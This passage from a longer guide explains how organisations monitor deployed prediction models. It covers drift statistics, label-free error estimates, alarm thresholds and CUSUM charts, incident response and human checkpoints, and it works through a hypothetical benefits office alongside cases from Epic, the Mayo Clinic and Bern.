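The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* needs no bands. For every possible score s, staff calculate the share of claims that score s or less, once for the baseline and once for the current month. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

KS = largest value over all s of |current share at or below s − baseline share at or below s|

If the two samples each contain n claims, a gap is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds about 1.36 × √(2 ÷ n). That threshold is 19 percentage points with 100 claims in each month, 1.9 points with 10,000, and 0.2 points for a national agency with a million claims a month. Random variation shrinks as samples grow, so the test can detect smaller differences. Real populations always change slightly from month to month, so a large enough sample will produce a significant result however small the change.

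Potgieter and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets from a South African financial company, each with 10,000 cases in 20 bands. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gave the highest level of warning for all six. Lewis's cut-offs gave a milder warning for one and none for the other five. The researchers propose a different statistic, the sum of (current share − baseline share)² ÷ baseline share, and test whether the change exceeds a tolerable amount, which is a better question than whether anything has changed. However, their recommended tolerance also shrinks as the sample grows. In one dataset that their method marked red, every band held between 440 and 572 cases, compared with 500 in the baseline, a difference that a bank might reasonably ignore. An organisation with a lot of data would do better to set the tolerance by the consequences of a shift.

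### Comparing many inputs at once

Tests that check one input at a time miss changes in how inputs combine. The office might receive the usual number of claims from part-time workers and the usual number from people with large savings, but the part-time workers are now the ones with large savings. Tan and colleagues at American Express designed a method that compares all the inputs together and runs quickly on very large datasets.

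One paper describes a drift test that uses three sets of data: the training data, a reference set from the same distribution, and the new data. The test splits each set into equal batches and matches the batches up. For each match, it calculates the distance from the training batch to the reference batch and to the new batch. If nothing has changed, the two distances should be equal on average. A paired t-test checks whether the mean difference is zero, and a small p-value signals drift. The paper calls this statistical process control, after the methods factories use to monitor production lines. Small batches make the test faster because the time needed to compute some distances grows with the cube of the number of cases.

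In simulations with no drift, the batch method raised false alarms 3% to 6% of the time, close to the 5% target. How well it detected real drift depended heavily on the measure of distance. When Tan and colleagues raised the mean of all 100 inputs by 0.04 standard deviations, maximum mean discrepancy missed the change in 1% of simulations and earth mover's distance missed it in 89%. When they made the inputs slightly correlated instead, Kullback–Leibler divergence missed the change in at most 5% of simulations, while separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on each input missed it in at least 91%. Staff rarely know in advance which kind of drift to expect. The researchers also trained a classifier to combine several tests, and the best version was right 71% of the time, but they trained and tested it on the same kinds of drift.

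All the data in these experiments were artificial and normally distributed, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would perform on card payments or benefit claims. The method also shares a weakness with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test: it tests for any difference at all, even a shift of 0.04 standard deviations that might not change a single decision.

On real data too, input shifts can be a poor guide to model failure. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes experiments on eight public datasets. PSI and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test easily found changes in the inputs, but they did not show when the models got worse, and they produced too many false positives.

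### Estimating errors from the scores

A dashboard can estimate the error rate more directly from the model's scores. If the scores are well calibrated, each one shows how likely the model is to be wrong about that claim. A paid claim with a score of 10% has a 10% chance of being ineligible, and a high-band claim with a score of 95% has a 5% chance of being eligible. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of errors without any labels.

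With the office's raw average scores of 2%, 16% and 85% in the three bands:

Estimated errors = 5,000 × 0.02 + 3,000 × 0.16 + 2,000 × 0.15 = 880

The real number is 500, because the scores in the upper two bands are badly calibrated. Staff can use older labelled claims to replace the scores with the frequencies they observed, which were 2%, 10% and 95%. The estimate is then 100 + 300 + 100 = 500, which is correct for as long as those frequencies hold. Here is how the corrected estimate would do in four different months:

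| What happens | Bands | PSI | Estimated errors | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 50/30/20 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| More people apply who resemble earlier high-band claimants | 40/30/30 | 0.063 | 530 | 530 |
| A payroll fault moves 1,000 typical low-band claims into the high band | 40/30/30 | 0.063 | 530 | 1,460 |
| Parliament lowers the savings limit | 50/30/20 | 0 | 500 | 700 |

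In the month with the payroll fault, 980 of the 1,000 misplaced claims are eligible, but the estimate counts them like any other high-band claims. The bands, the index and the estimate are the same as in the harmless month above it.

Research on these methods has mostly made the estimates more useful without removing that limitation. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (2025) extends them from accuracy to other measures, such as precision, and adds confidence intervals. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) found that averaging a model's confidence often beat more complex estimators on artificial data, though the best choice depended heavily on the case. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) adapts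 the calibration to the new mix of inputs, which would help when the mix of claimants changes but not when the savings limit does. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) calls calibration "an assumption" between one refit and the next.

Any method of estimating a model's error rate from unlabelled data needs assumptions about how the data has changed. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) gives a short proof. A method that is reliable whenever P(y | x) stays fixed must give wrong answers in some cases where P(x | y) stays fixed instead, meaning that eligible and ineligible claims each look as they always did but their proportions change. This is because the same unlabelled data can fit both kinds of change, which imply different error rates.

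Medical images are a harder test than artificial data. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, calibrated confidence separately for each class, because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. They tested this on two sets of everyday photographs and on skin lesion images from seven collections that the model had not trained on. On average, the estimates of accuracy were off by 5.8 percentage points, compared with 6.6 for calibration that treated all classes alike. Estimates of sensitivity, the share of true cases that a model finds, were off by 15 points instead of 20. In a test with only the two rarest classes of photograph, estimated accuracy was still off by 21.7 points. Estimates this rough could reveal a collapse in accuracy, but they would not show the benefits office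 that its error rate had gone from 5% to 7%.

### Telling a data fault from a real change

Leest and colleagues tested what happens when an estimator relies on the wrong explanation for a shift. Their model predicted which users would leave a music streaming service. In one scenario, more users were actually inactive. In another, a failed link between two tables set the recorded activity of half the users to zero, although their listening had not changed. In the recorded data, the relation between activity and leaving then appears to change, because many users recorded as inactive now stay.

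The study compared two estimators. *Importance weighting* gives more weight to older labelled cases that resemble the current ones, much like the calculation above for people with several employers. *Optimal transport* matches each new case to an older one and uses its label. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1.

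| Scenario | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Activity records failed to link | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimator did well only in the scenario that matched its assumption. When both scenarios occurred together, assuming that nothing had changed would have worked better than using either estimator.

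The researchers propose recording how the software produced each input, for instance whether a link succeeded and how old the data were. Engineers can then reproduce the fault on older labelled cases, reweight those cases to match the current population, and run the model on them to estimate its current performance and how much a repair would improve it. At the benefits office, staff could blank the payroll fields of 1,000 old claims and count the new errors. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, handling the fault and the population change separately generally improved both estimates. However, the main experiments start from faults that have already been identified, and finding faults is often difficult.

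### Disagreement between models

Another approach doesn't estimate the error rate at all. Many slightly different models can fit the same training data about equally well. They tend to agree about familiar cases and disagree about unfamiliar ones, so growing disagreement may be a sign that the model is out of its depth. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, built a method on this idea and called it D3M, for Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring. It has three steps:

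1. **Train.** Developers train a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each case. The average over this range gives the model's ordinary prediction.
2. **Calibrate.** They draw a batch of cases, say 50, that the model has not trained on but that come from the same source. From the plausible scores, they generate many alternative sets of predictions for the batch. For each set, they calculate the share of cases in which it differs from the ordinary predictions, and they keep the highest share. They repeat this for many batches to learn how high the figure goes when nothing has changed.
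3. **Deploy.** Staff collect 50 new cases without labels and calculate the highest disagreement in the same way. They raise an alarm if it reaches the top 10% of the figures from the calibration step.

Suppose the highest disagreement was below 12% in nine out of ten calibration batches at the benefits office. A new batch with 18% would raise an alarm. With this limit, about one batch in ten will raise a false alarm if nothing has changed, but staff can choose a stricter one.

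Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three public datasets where they knew the model's performance had dropped: heart disease patients from different hospitals, everyday photographs, and slides of lymph node tissue. The table shows how often D3M and Detectron, an older method that also uses disagreement, detected the drop.

| Dataset | D3M, 10 cases | D3M, 20 cases | D3M, 50 cases | Detectron, 50 cases |
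|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 38% | 25% | 69% | 82% |
| Photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% | 83% |
| Lymph node slides | 89% | 93% | 99% | 96% |

Detectron did better on two of the three datasets with 50 cases, but it needs the original training data and further training during use. D3M needs neither, which matters when the training data are medical records. However, its 69% on heart disease is an average of ten runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 points.

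A fourth dataset, drawn from hospital records, was used to test a model that predicted whether patients in general internal medicine would die within 14 days. The researchers trained the model on data from before 2018 and applied it to later half-year periods. The patients changed over time but the model's performance barely did, and D3M raised few false alarms compared with the other methods. The researchers then trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on mixtures of that group and other age groups. Performance clearly fell, and D3M and every other method detected the drop. The hospital results are therefore better evidence that D3M ignores harmless changes than that it detects harmful ones other methods would miss.

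D3M also needs careful tuning. If developers set the randomness of its alternative predictions too high, it detects every failure but also raises constant false alarms. The paper's guarantees depend on assumptions about the shift. D3M would probably miss errors caused by a new savings limit too, because the claims would look familiar and the alternative predictions would be wrong in the same way as the ordinary ones.

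### When decisions change the outcomes

Even when labels arrive, the organisation's own decisions may have shaped them. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would die under ordinary care. Doctors act on the warning and save 20 of those 40. The records then show 20 deaths among 100 flagged patients, so the model's precision appears to be 20% instead of 40%, and it would appear even lower if the doctors had saved more. If the hospital retrains the model on these records without accounting for the treatment, the new version will give such patients lower scores, and doctors may treat them less urgently.

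The effect can also make a model look more accurate than it is. A lender might charge higher interest to borrowers with poor scores, and the larger payments might push some of them into default. Each default then counts as a correct prediction, although the borrower might have repaid a cheaper loan.

At the benefits office, the main problem is which claims staff investigate. If they investigate only high-band claims, they find 1,900 ineligible claims and record the 400 ineligible claims in other bands as eligible. The measured false negative rate is then zero, although the true rate is 17.4%. A model retrained on these records would learn to treat claims like the missed 400 as eligible and would give them even lower scores.

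### Random audits

A random audit can fix much of this problem. Staff select some claims at random, regardless of their scores, and an auditor who cannot see the score or the original decision determines the right answer. The labels no longer depend on the model. They also arrive sooner, because the auditor can ask for payslips now instead of waiting for an appeal.

An audit can reveal the effect of the new savings limit. In the monthly sample of 400 automatically paid claims, staff would expect to find 30 ineligible ones instead of the usual 20. Chance could explain that difference in a single month, but over three months they would expect 90 instead of 60, a gap that chance would rarely produce.

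The office should audit refusals as well. If staff recheck 100 of the month's 1,900 refusals and find five mistakes, the best estimate is 95 wrongful refusals, with a 95% confidence interval from about 30 to 215. This estimate is imprecise, but the office would have found only 38 wrongful refusals from successful appeals alone.

The lottery can give some claims a higher chance of being audited than others. The office could audit one in 20 ordinary claims and one in two claims from people with several employers, as long as it counts each mistake in the first group as 20 and each in the second as two. It can also use the labels from these audits to recalibrate the scores, which keeps the error estimates between audits closer to the truth.

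This information costs a lender more, because checking a refused applicant's file does not show whether they would have repaid, so the lender has to lend to some of them. If it approves 50 refused applicants at random for loans of £1,000 and 15 repay nothing, it loses £15,000 in principal, and the results still take months. A hospital has even fewer options, since it cannot withhold treatment from a random sample of flagged patients just to check whether its model was right.

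## When should an alarm sound, and what should follow?

Most numbers on a dashboard move every week for no reason worth investigating. The benefits office has to decide how far each one may move before somebody looks into it, and what that person does next. The usual rule, in the form given by *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), is to raise an alarm when:

current performance < baseline performance − margin

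A small margin produces false alarms, and a large one misses failures.

### Missed faults and false alarms

Suppose the office receives 500 claims on each of 20 working days a month. On a normal day about 100 of them land in the high band, and chance makes that count vary with a standard deviation of about nine. A payroll fault then raises the average to 120 a day. The office could put its threshold in several places:

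| Alarm when daily referrals exceed | False alarms | Chance of missing the fault on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| 109 | 35 a year | 14% |
| 118 | 5 a year | 44% |
| 127 | About one every three years | 78% |

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a false alarm takes an analyst an hour, and the fault puts 20 eligible people a day at risk of losing money, 35 wasted hours a year is a small burden by comparison. If the fault persists, the strictest threshold is also less bad than it looks, because it has about a 70% chance of catching the fault within five days.

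Faults are rare, so most alarms are false even with a reasonable threshold. If a fault like this one is present on one day in 100, the middle threshold produces about two false alarms and 0.6 true ones every 100 days, so about one alarm in five is real.

Ready-made thresholds are a poor substitute for this kind of calculation. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* suggests, for example, alerting when the population stability index exceeds 0.25 or when accuracy differs between groups by more than 10%. At the benefits office, the first alert would not sound even if the high band doubled. The second would sound every month, because accuracy is 84% for people with several employers and about 96% for everyone else.

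### Two false alarms a day

A large dashboard multiplies the problem. Suppose the office checks 200 indicators every day, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm:

200 × 0.01 = 2 false alarms a day

That makes 40 false alarms a month. If one real fault also sets off one alarm each month, 40 of the 41 alarms are false. Staff develop *alarm fatigue*, which means they learn to close alarms without looking, including the real one.

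The office could make every threshold stricter. With a false alarm rate of 0.025% per indicator, it would expect one false alarm every 20 working days, but small faults would go unnoticed for longer. Or it could sound an alarm only after two bad days in a row. This would cut false alarms to about one every 50 days if the days are independent, but it would delay alarms by a day.

Having fewer alarms is often better. An indicator that nobody would act on can stay on the dashboard without an alarm, and 30 indicators that depend on the same payroll feed can share one. Dolin and colleagues propose separate statistical tests for changes in the data and for falls in performance. The office could then give alarms about data changes a lower priority, since many of these changes do no harm.

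### Epic's sepsis alerts

Alarm fatigue has long been a problem in hospitals, and AI models can add to it. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US maker of health records software, released a model that alerts staff to patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. These alerts are about patients, but the same arithmetic applies to alerts about faults in a model.

A 2021 study led by Andrew Wong independently tested the model and found it much weaker than hospitals had reason to expect. At standard thresholds, it caught 33% of sepsis cases among admitted patients, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. These figures also appear in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. A common measure of such models is the AUROC, the chance that a random patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a random patient who does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.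 *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later put the model's AUROC at 0.65 across three studies, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version beat the first at every site, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged visits involved sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version. Staff would still have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts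 but does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

Each hospital has to set its own alarm threshold, because the score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another. The first site would have missed more cases if it had used the second's threshold. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

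### Control charts and cumulative sums

A *control chart* plots a measurement over time against two limits, typically three standard deviations above and below its usual value. Factories have long used them to tell ordinary variation from a change with a specific cause. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes a proposal to apply the same idea to clinical AI.

Suppose the office splits its monthly audit of 400 automatically paid claims into 100 a week. Auditors usually find five ineligible claims a week, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. The upper limit is then about 11.5, so 12 ineligible claims in one week would raise an alarm.

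A control chart of this kind judges each week separately, which makes it slow to catch a gradual decline. A *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses from week to week:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − target − allowance)

Here x_t is the number of ineligible claims this week, and the target is the usual five. The allowance, here one, is the excess the office tolerates. It is often set at half the increase the office wants to detect. The sum cannot fall below zero, so a run of good weeks cannot offset later bad ones. The office raises an alarm when the sum exceeds 10.

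| Week | Ineligible claims found | Control chart | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | No alarm | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | No alarm | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | No alarm | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | No alarm | 1 |
| 5 | 8 | No alarm | 3 |
| 6 | 7 | No alarm | 4 |
| 7 | 9 | No alarm | 7 |
| 8 | 8 | No alarm | 9 |
| 9 | 10 | No alarm | 13: alarm |

By week 9 the auditors have found 65 ineligible claims instead of the expected 45, although no single week looks unusual. The sum was last at zero in week 3, so the decline probably began around week 4.

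Both charts need a stable baseline. If staff reset the target each month to the latest average, the target will follow a slow decline and neither chart will detect it.

The alarm limit for a cumulative sum usually comes from simulation. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) ran old chest X-rays from British hospitals through two commercial AI products as if the products were in use. For each medical finding, such as an enlarged aorta, they simulated 5,000 runs in which nothing had changed and chose a limit that about 5% of the runs crossed. At one hospital trust, four findings set off alarms. The researchers accept that some of these may be due to chance, because they ran many charts without correcting for the number. With 100 such charts, about five would sound an alarm even if nothing had changed.

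Their system also flagged 78 of 898 X-rays as unusual, and 90% of these had real image problems, such as a badly positioned patient. This does not establish that the alarm works well, because the researchers set the threshold to flag a little under a tenth of the images whatever their quality, and they do not report how many of the other 820 had similar problems.

### Small groups need longer windows

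The measured error rate for a small group is noisy. If the model is usually wrong about a share p of a group's claims, and the office has n labelled claims from the group, the standard deviation of the measured error rate is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). Halving that standard deviation takes four times as many labelled claims.

Suppose seasonal farm workers make 40 claims a month and the model usually gets 10% of them wrong. With limits three standard deviations from the usual rate, a chart of single months would raise an alarm only when the error rate passed 24%. With three months of claims the limit falls to 18%, and with twelve months to 14%. However, a long window can hide a sudden fault. If the error rate jumps to 30% for one month, the twelve-month average rises only to about 12%. The office therefore needs a short window to catch sudden faults and a long one to catch smaller, lasting differences.

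An alarm at an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland, may have been false. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of a standard way to log every use of a medical model, including a pilot in Bern with a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. A cumulative sum chart compared the model's AUROC for men and women over 18-day periods. The chart crossed its limit of 0.225 once, reaching 0.231, and then fell back. The researchers think small patient numbers probably caused the spike, which is plausible because the pilot included only 64 women, or about ten per period. But over the whole pilot, the AUROC for circulatory failure was also lower for women, at 0.81 compared with 0.87 for men, so the difference still deserves attention.

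In another of the pilots, a model that predicts missed appointments at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, badly underestimated the rate for evening appointments. It predicted that 31.7% of patients would miss them, and 58.5% did. Evening appointments made up 0.07% of 2.9 million predictions.

### From alarm to diagnosis

Naveed and colleagues found that existing tools largely automate detection and notification, but people still do much of the work of configuring monitors, investigating problems and responding to them.

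An organisation should settle who does this work before launch, because an incident is a bad time to argue about who may switch the system off. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* recommends a written plan with alert thresholds, responsible people, escalation routes and criteria for going back to an earlier version. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), Britain's Royal College of Radiologists asks each department to name a person responsible for monitoring and to set its own escalation thresholds. The benefits office might use three levels:

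| Severity | Example | Owner | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | More referrals, with no sign of extra errors | Data analyst | Within five working days |
| Medium | The cumulative sum for the weekly audit passes its limit | Manager of the decision system | Within one working day |
| High | Eligible people are losing money | Duty manager, who can halt decisions | Within one hour |

Severity should depend on the harm to claimants, including how many people it affects, whether it is continuing and whether the office can undo it. Even a small fault is severe if it leaves a few families without money for food. At the highest level, the duty manager first limits the harm, for instance by holding all refusals that rely on the suspect payroll data, and then looks for the cause.

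The owner then checks whether the measurement itself has broken. If it hasn't, the owner reviews the record of recent changes to software, forms, data feeds and laws. Grouping the errors by employer, office and date can narrow the search, and running stored claims through the system with the suspected fault can confirm the cause.

### Alarms at the Mayo Clinic and in Bern

The Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, monitors 17 radiology algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Staff there receive automatic emails about technical failures, check control charts weekly and review each algorithm once a year, as Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe. Users report errors through tickets, which software sorts by severity and sends to the IT team. The paper describes four problems in detail:

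| Signal | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly runs of an algorithm for brain scans fell to zero | The description attached to the scans had changed, so the software no longer sent them to the algorithm | Staff ran it on request, then updated the routing rules |
| Weekly runs of a prostate algorithm fell to zero | Changes to the technical architecture had cut it off | The clinic retired it, because another model could do the job |
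| Radiologists' recorded responses to one algorithm rose sharply | A new user was responding to the wrong algorithm's results | Staff explained the mistake and improved the training materials |
| An algorithm that outlines arteries failed more often | New scanners produced larger images and thinner slices | Staff stopped sending it those images and developed a new model |

All four signals had real causes, but they are selected examples. Cook and colleagues do not give the total number of alarms, so the share of false alarms is unknown. Simple counts of runs, clicks and failures were enough to find all four signals, none of which was a measured fall in medical accuracy.

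Staff took a long time to diagnose the artery problem because each ticket looked like a separate case. They saw the pattern only when they pooled the failures for the annual review. In the meantime, specialists needed a median of 44 minutes to do the work without the algorithm, compared with 19 minutes with it. Some large scans ran for over an hour before they failed, longer than the work usually took by hand. Grouping the tickets by scanner every month might have revealed the cause sooner.

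In Bern, the most useful findings came from clinicians' complaints and researchers' analysis rather than from an alarm. Clinicians complained that the model sent too many alerts just after patients arrived, when doctors were already at the bedside. In the logs, 16.5% of alerts came in the first hour, and the unit stopped sending those to doctors. Noori and colleagues also found a fault that clinicians could not see. Among patients whose circulation would fail within eight hours, the average risk score fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as their latest blood test aged from under two hours to over 22. A doctor might have taken the falling score as a sign that the patient was improving. An alarm on the age of the data could catch this fault, but somebody first had to discover that old data lowered the score.

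### Choosing a response

The right response depends on the cause. One workable set of rules for the benefits office would be:

| Response | When it fits | Main risk | Who approves it | Evidence needed to return to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the data feed | Inputs are missing or wrong | The repair introduces a new error | Manager of the decision system | Stored claims from the incident now get the right scores |
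| Move the threshold | Scores still rank claims well but run too high or too low | Fewer errors of one kind, more of the other | Director | Error rates for each group on recent labelled claims |
| Refer more cases | Errors are concentrated in one band or group | Reviewers have too little time | Head of the review team | An audit finds normal error rates without the extra referrals |
| Return to the earlier model | The fault arrived with a new version | The earlier model may not suit current claims | Manager of the decision system | The corrected version does better on the same recent claims |
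| Use a manual process | No version is reliable | Long delays | Director | A trial run in which staff still make every decision |
| Suspend decisions | Serious harm is continuing | Claimants wait for money | Duty manager | The cause, a tested repair and the director's consent |
| Retrain the model | The relation between claims and right answers has changed | The new model learns from bad labels | Governance committee | All the tests from before launch, then a trial run |

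Stopping the system should require less approval than restarting it. A duty manager who has to find the director before stopping it will lose hours, while a restart can usually wait for a second opinion.

A new threshold can be enough when the model still ranks cases well. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast screening site where a software upgrade to the X-ray equipment tripled the share of women an AI tool flagged for recall, to nearly 50%. The team set a threshold for the new software, and the recall rate returned to normal while the tool still found most of the cancers. A related remedy corrects the scores themselves:

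ln(p′ ÷ (1 − p′)) = a + b × ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Here p is the old score and p′ is the corrected one. Changing a moves all scores up or down, and changing b spreads them out or draws them together. Staff estimate only these two numbers, which takes far fewer labelled claims than training a new model. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management* recommends starting with this correction and retraining only if it fails.

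A fallback plan that sends more cases to human review works only if the office has enough reviewers. Its ten reviewers handle 2,000 claims a month. Adding the middle band would raise that to 5,000, and a fully manual process would need 50 reviewers working at the same pace.

Going back to the earlier model helps if the new version caused the problem, but not if the payroll feed broke or parliament changed the law, because both versions would make the same mistakes. Suspending the system entirely may also be unnecessary. In an illustrative case from the Royal College, a hospital's tool for prioritising urgent head scans was unsuitable for children, so the hospital kept it for adults and moved every child's scan to the top of the list.

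Retraining is often the slowest response and the easiest to misuse. *High Time for Pathology AI* treats it as an option once staff know the cause of a shift, not as an automatic reaction. At Mount Sinai, the appointment model's AUROC fell by up to 0.084 during severe weather. Clinics could rely on the model less on those days, since the storm would be over before a new one was ready. When the savings limit changes, the benefits office can write the new limit into its rules the same day and retrain later, when it has enough correct labels.

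### Evidence for a restart

When an alarm stops, that is only weak evidence that the problem was fixed. The measurement may have returned to normal by chance, or because the affected people stopped applying. *High Time for Pathology AI* calls for a fresh validation, where warranted, before a changed system goes back into use, along with a named approver and a way to undo the update. *PRIME 2.0* asks developers to repeat every pre-launch test whenever they refine a model. Even a new threshold or a changed input mapping calls for a new performance assessment, according to *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*.

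An apparently routine software update can affect patient care. In another case from the Royal College, a hospital updated software that measures lung nodules, then compared the two versions on the same scans. The number of nodules detected differed in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to change their follow-up care.

The benefits office could test a repaired payroll feed by checking 300 recent claims against payslips. If it finds no wrong records, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong. It could then let the system decide a tenth of claims for two weeks, with a larger audit than usual, before restoring the rest. Someone other than the engineer who made the repair should approve each step.

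### Correcting decisions already made

Repairing the system does not help the people it has already harmed. Suppose the payroll fault put 300 eligible claims in the high band and reviewers wrongly refused 60 of them. If 5% of those 60 claimants appeal, the office will hear from three and will have to find the other 57 itself.

The search begins with the date the fault started, which may be weeks before the alarm. Staff list every decision since then that used the faulty data, and add a margin because the date is uncertain. They recheck the refusals first, starting with people who have lost their only income. The office then restores payments, pays arrears and tells claimants what happened without waiting for them to complain. Overpayments are less urgent, and recovering them from people who filled in the form honestly could do further harm.

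Guidance for hospitals includes a version of this duty. In an example from the Royal College, the rate at which radiologists and an AI tool disagree about cases of collapsed lung rises from 3% to 8% over two audits. The hospital then reviews the affected cases and watches new ones more closely until it understands the cause.

To do any of this, the office needs a record of each claim's inputs as they were on the day, the score, the model version, the thresholds and the final decision. Luis and colleagues lost part of their monitoring data from one of their two hospital trusts because the platform kept it for only 30 days. A benefits appeal can take months, so the office should keep its records at least until the time for appeals has passed. It should also mark the affected claims so that nobody later uses wrongful refusals to train a model or set a baseline.

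## Where in the process should a person sign off?

A checkpoint after the decision can only repair harm, as with the 60 wrongful refusals that the benefits office had to find and reverse. A checkpoint before every decision could prevent more harm, but the office would need five times as many reviewers. A person can also sign off at several other points in the process, and most organisations need checkpoints at more than one.

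### Seven possible checkpoints

The table covers a decision system from launch to renewal. Its costs assume that the benefits office spends 12 minutes on each review or audit and three hours on each appeal.

| Checkpoint | Can catch | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval to launch | An unjustified purpose, or bias and errors that show up in tests | Anything that changes later | Weeks of testing, once |
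| Approval of model or threshold changes | A new version that does worse than the old one | Drift, which nobody has to approve | Days for each change |
| Review of every case | Individual errors, before they do harm | Patterns across cases | 2,000 hours a month |
| Referral of selected cases | Errors in the referred cases | Errors in all the others | 400 hours a month |
| Sampling afterwards | Steady errors in any band | Most individual errors | 100 hours a month for 500 claims |
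| Appeal | Errors that only the claimant can see | Wrongful payments, and people who do not appeal | 285 hours a month for 95 appeals |
| Renewal of permission to operate | A system that no longer justifies its errors | Sudden faults between renewals | Weeks of evaluation every year or two |

A system is easiest to reject at launch, because no claimant depends on it yet. EDPS describes researcher Johann Laux's proposal that organisations should first have to justify the system in a detailed report on its necessity, goals and expected outcomes. Whoever reads the report also needs the power to reject the system. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

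EDPS warns against approving a weak model in the belief that reviewers will catch its mistakes, since even well-trained people miss subtle faults.

A threshold change that looks minor can add a lot of work for reviewers. If the director lowers the cutoff for the high band so that the band holds 25% of claims instead of 20%, reviewers get 500 more claims and 100 more hours of work a month. She should see those figures and the error rates for each group before she approves the change.

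Referral works only if something identifies the cases that need a person. EDPS cautions that a system may continue with an unusual case despite high uncertainty unless its designers have built in a way to hand the case to a person. The benefits office can therefore refer some claims regardless of their score, such as when payroll records contradict the declared income or when a claimant describes hardship but has no documents.

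Sampling protects future claimants better than current ones. If auditors recheck 100 of the month's 1,900 refusals, a wrongly refused claimant has about a 5% chance of being among them. All 1,900 claimants can appeal and present facts that nobody at the office had, but appealing puts the work on people who have just lost money. They also need an explanation of the refusal that is clear enough to dispute.

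With a renewal date, permission to run a system lapses unless somebody makes the case for keeping it, rather than continuing until somebody makes the case against it. At renewal, the office could compare the model with current alternatives, including a few simple rules, as well as with its own performance at launch. Laux also proposes term limits or rotation for the people who oversee a system, so that they don't come to share the interests of its supplier or their own institution. Appointing a new panel at each renewal would provide that rotation.

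Besides the people who correct single cases and those who change the system, *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes a third group, who enforce laws and contracts. A hospital's compliance officer, for example, might use patients' reports to order retraining.

### Choosing between them

The more harm a mistake does and the harder it is to undo, the earlier a person should review the decision. If the benefits office pays an ineligible claim, it can often recover some of the money. If it refuses an eligible one, the claimant may fall behind on rent, and paying the benefit six months late will not reverse an eviction. The office can reasonably review refusals before they take effect and payments after they are made.

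Volume and speed limit where a person can sign off. Nobody can check each card payment in the second before it goes through, but the bank can make the automatic step easy to undo, for instance by holding a suspicious payment for an hour while someone looks at it.

The reviewer also needs information that the model lacks. Someone who sees only the score and the data behind it has little basis for disagreeing, but someone who can open the payslips or ring the employer may settle the question. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) similarly argues that people should decide which language model outputs to check first by considering the chance that an output is wrong, whether a review can correct the mistake, how much the mistake matters and the resources the review takes. In a benchmark test where reviewers could check 20% of outputs, ranking by risk alone did almost as well as ranking by review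 value on one measure. Ranking by review value left less harm on another, but that result depended on assumptions about which kinds of error reviewers could fix.

For the benefits office, these considerations lead to different checkpoints for different decisions:

| Decision | Harm if it is wrong | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a new claim | Usually mild and partly recoverable | Random audit afterwards |
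| Refuse a new claim | Severe and hard to undo | Review before the refusal takes effect |
| Stop a payment that someone lives on | Severe and immediate | Review, after contacting the claimant |
| Ask for a missing document | A few days' delay | No individual review, but waiting times on the dashboard |
| Move a threshold | Depends on the direction, and affects many claims | Director's approval |

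### A rule for referrals

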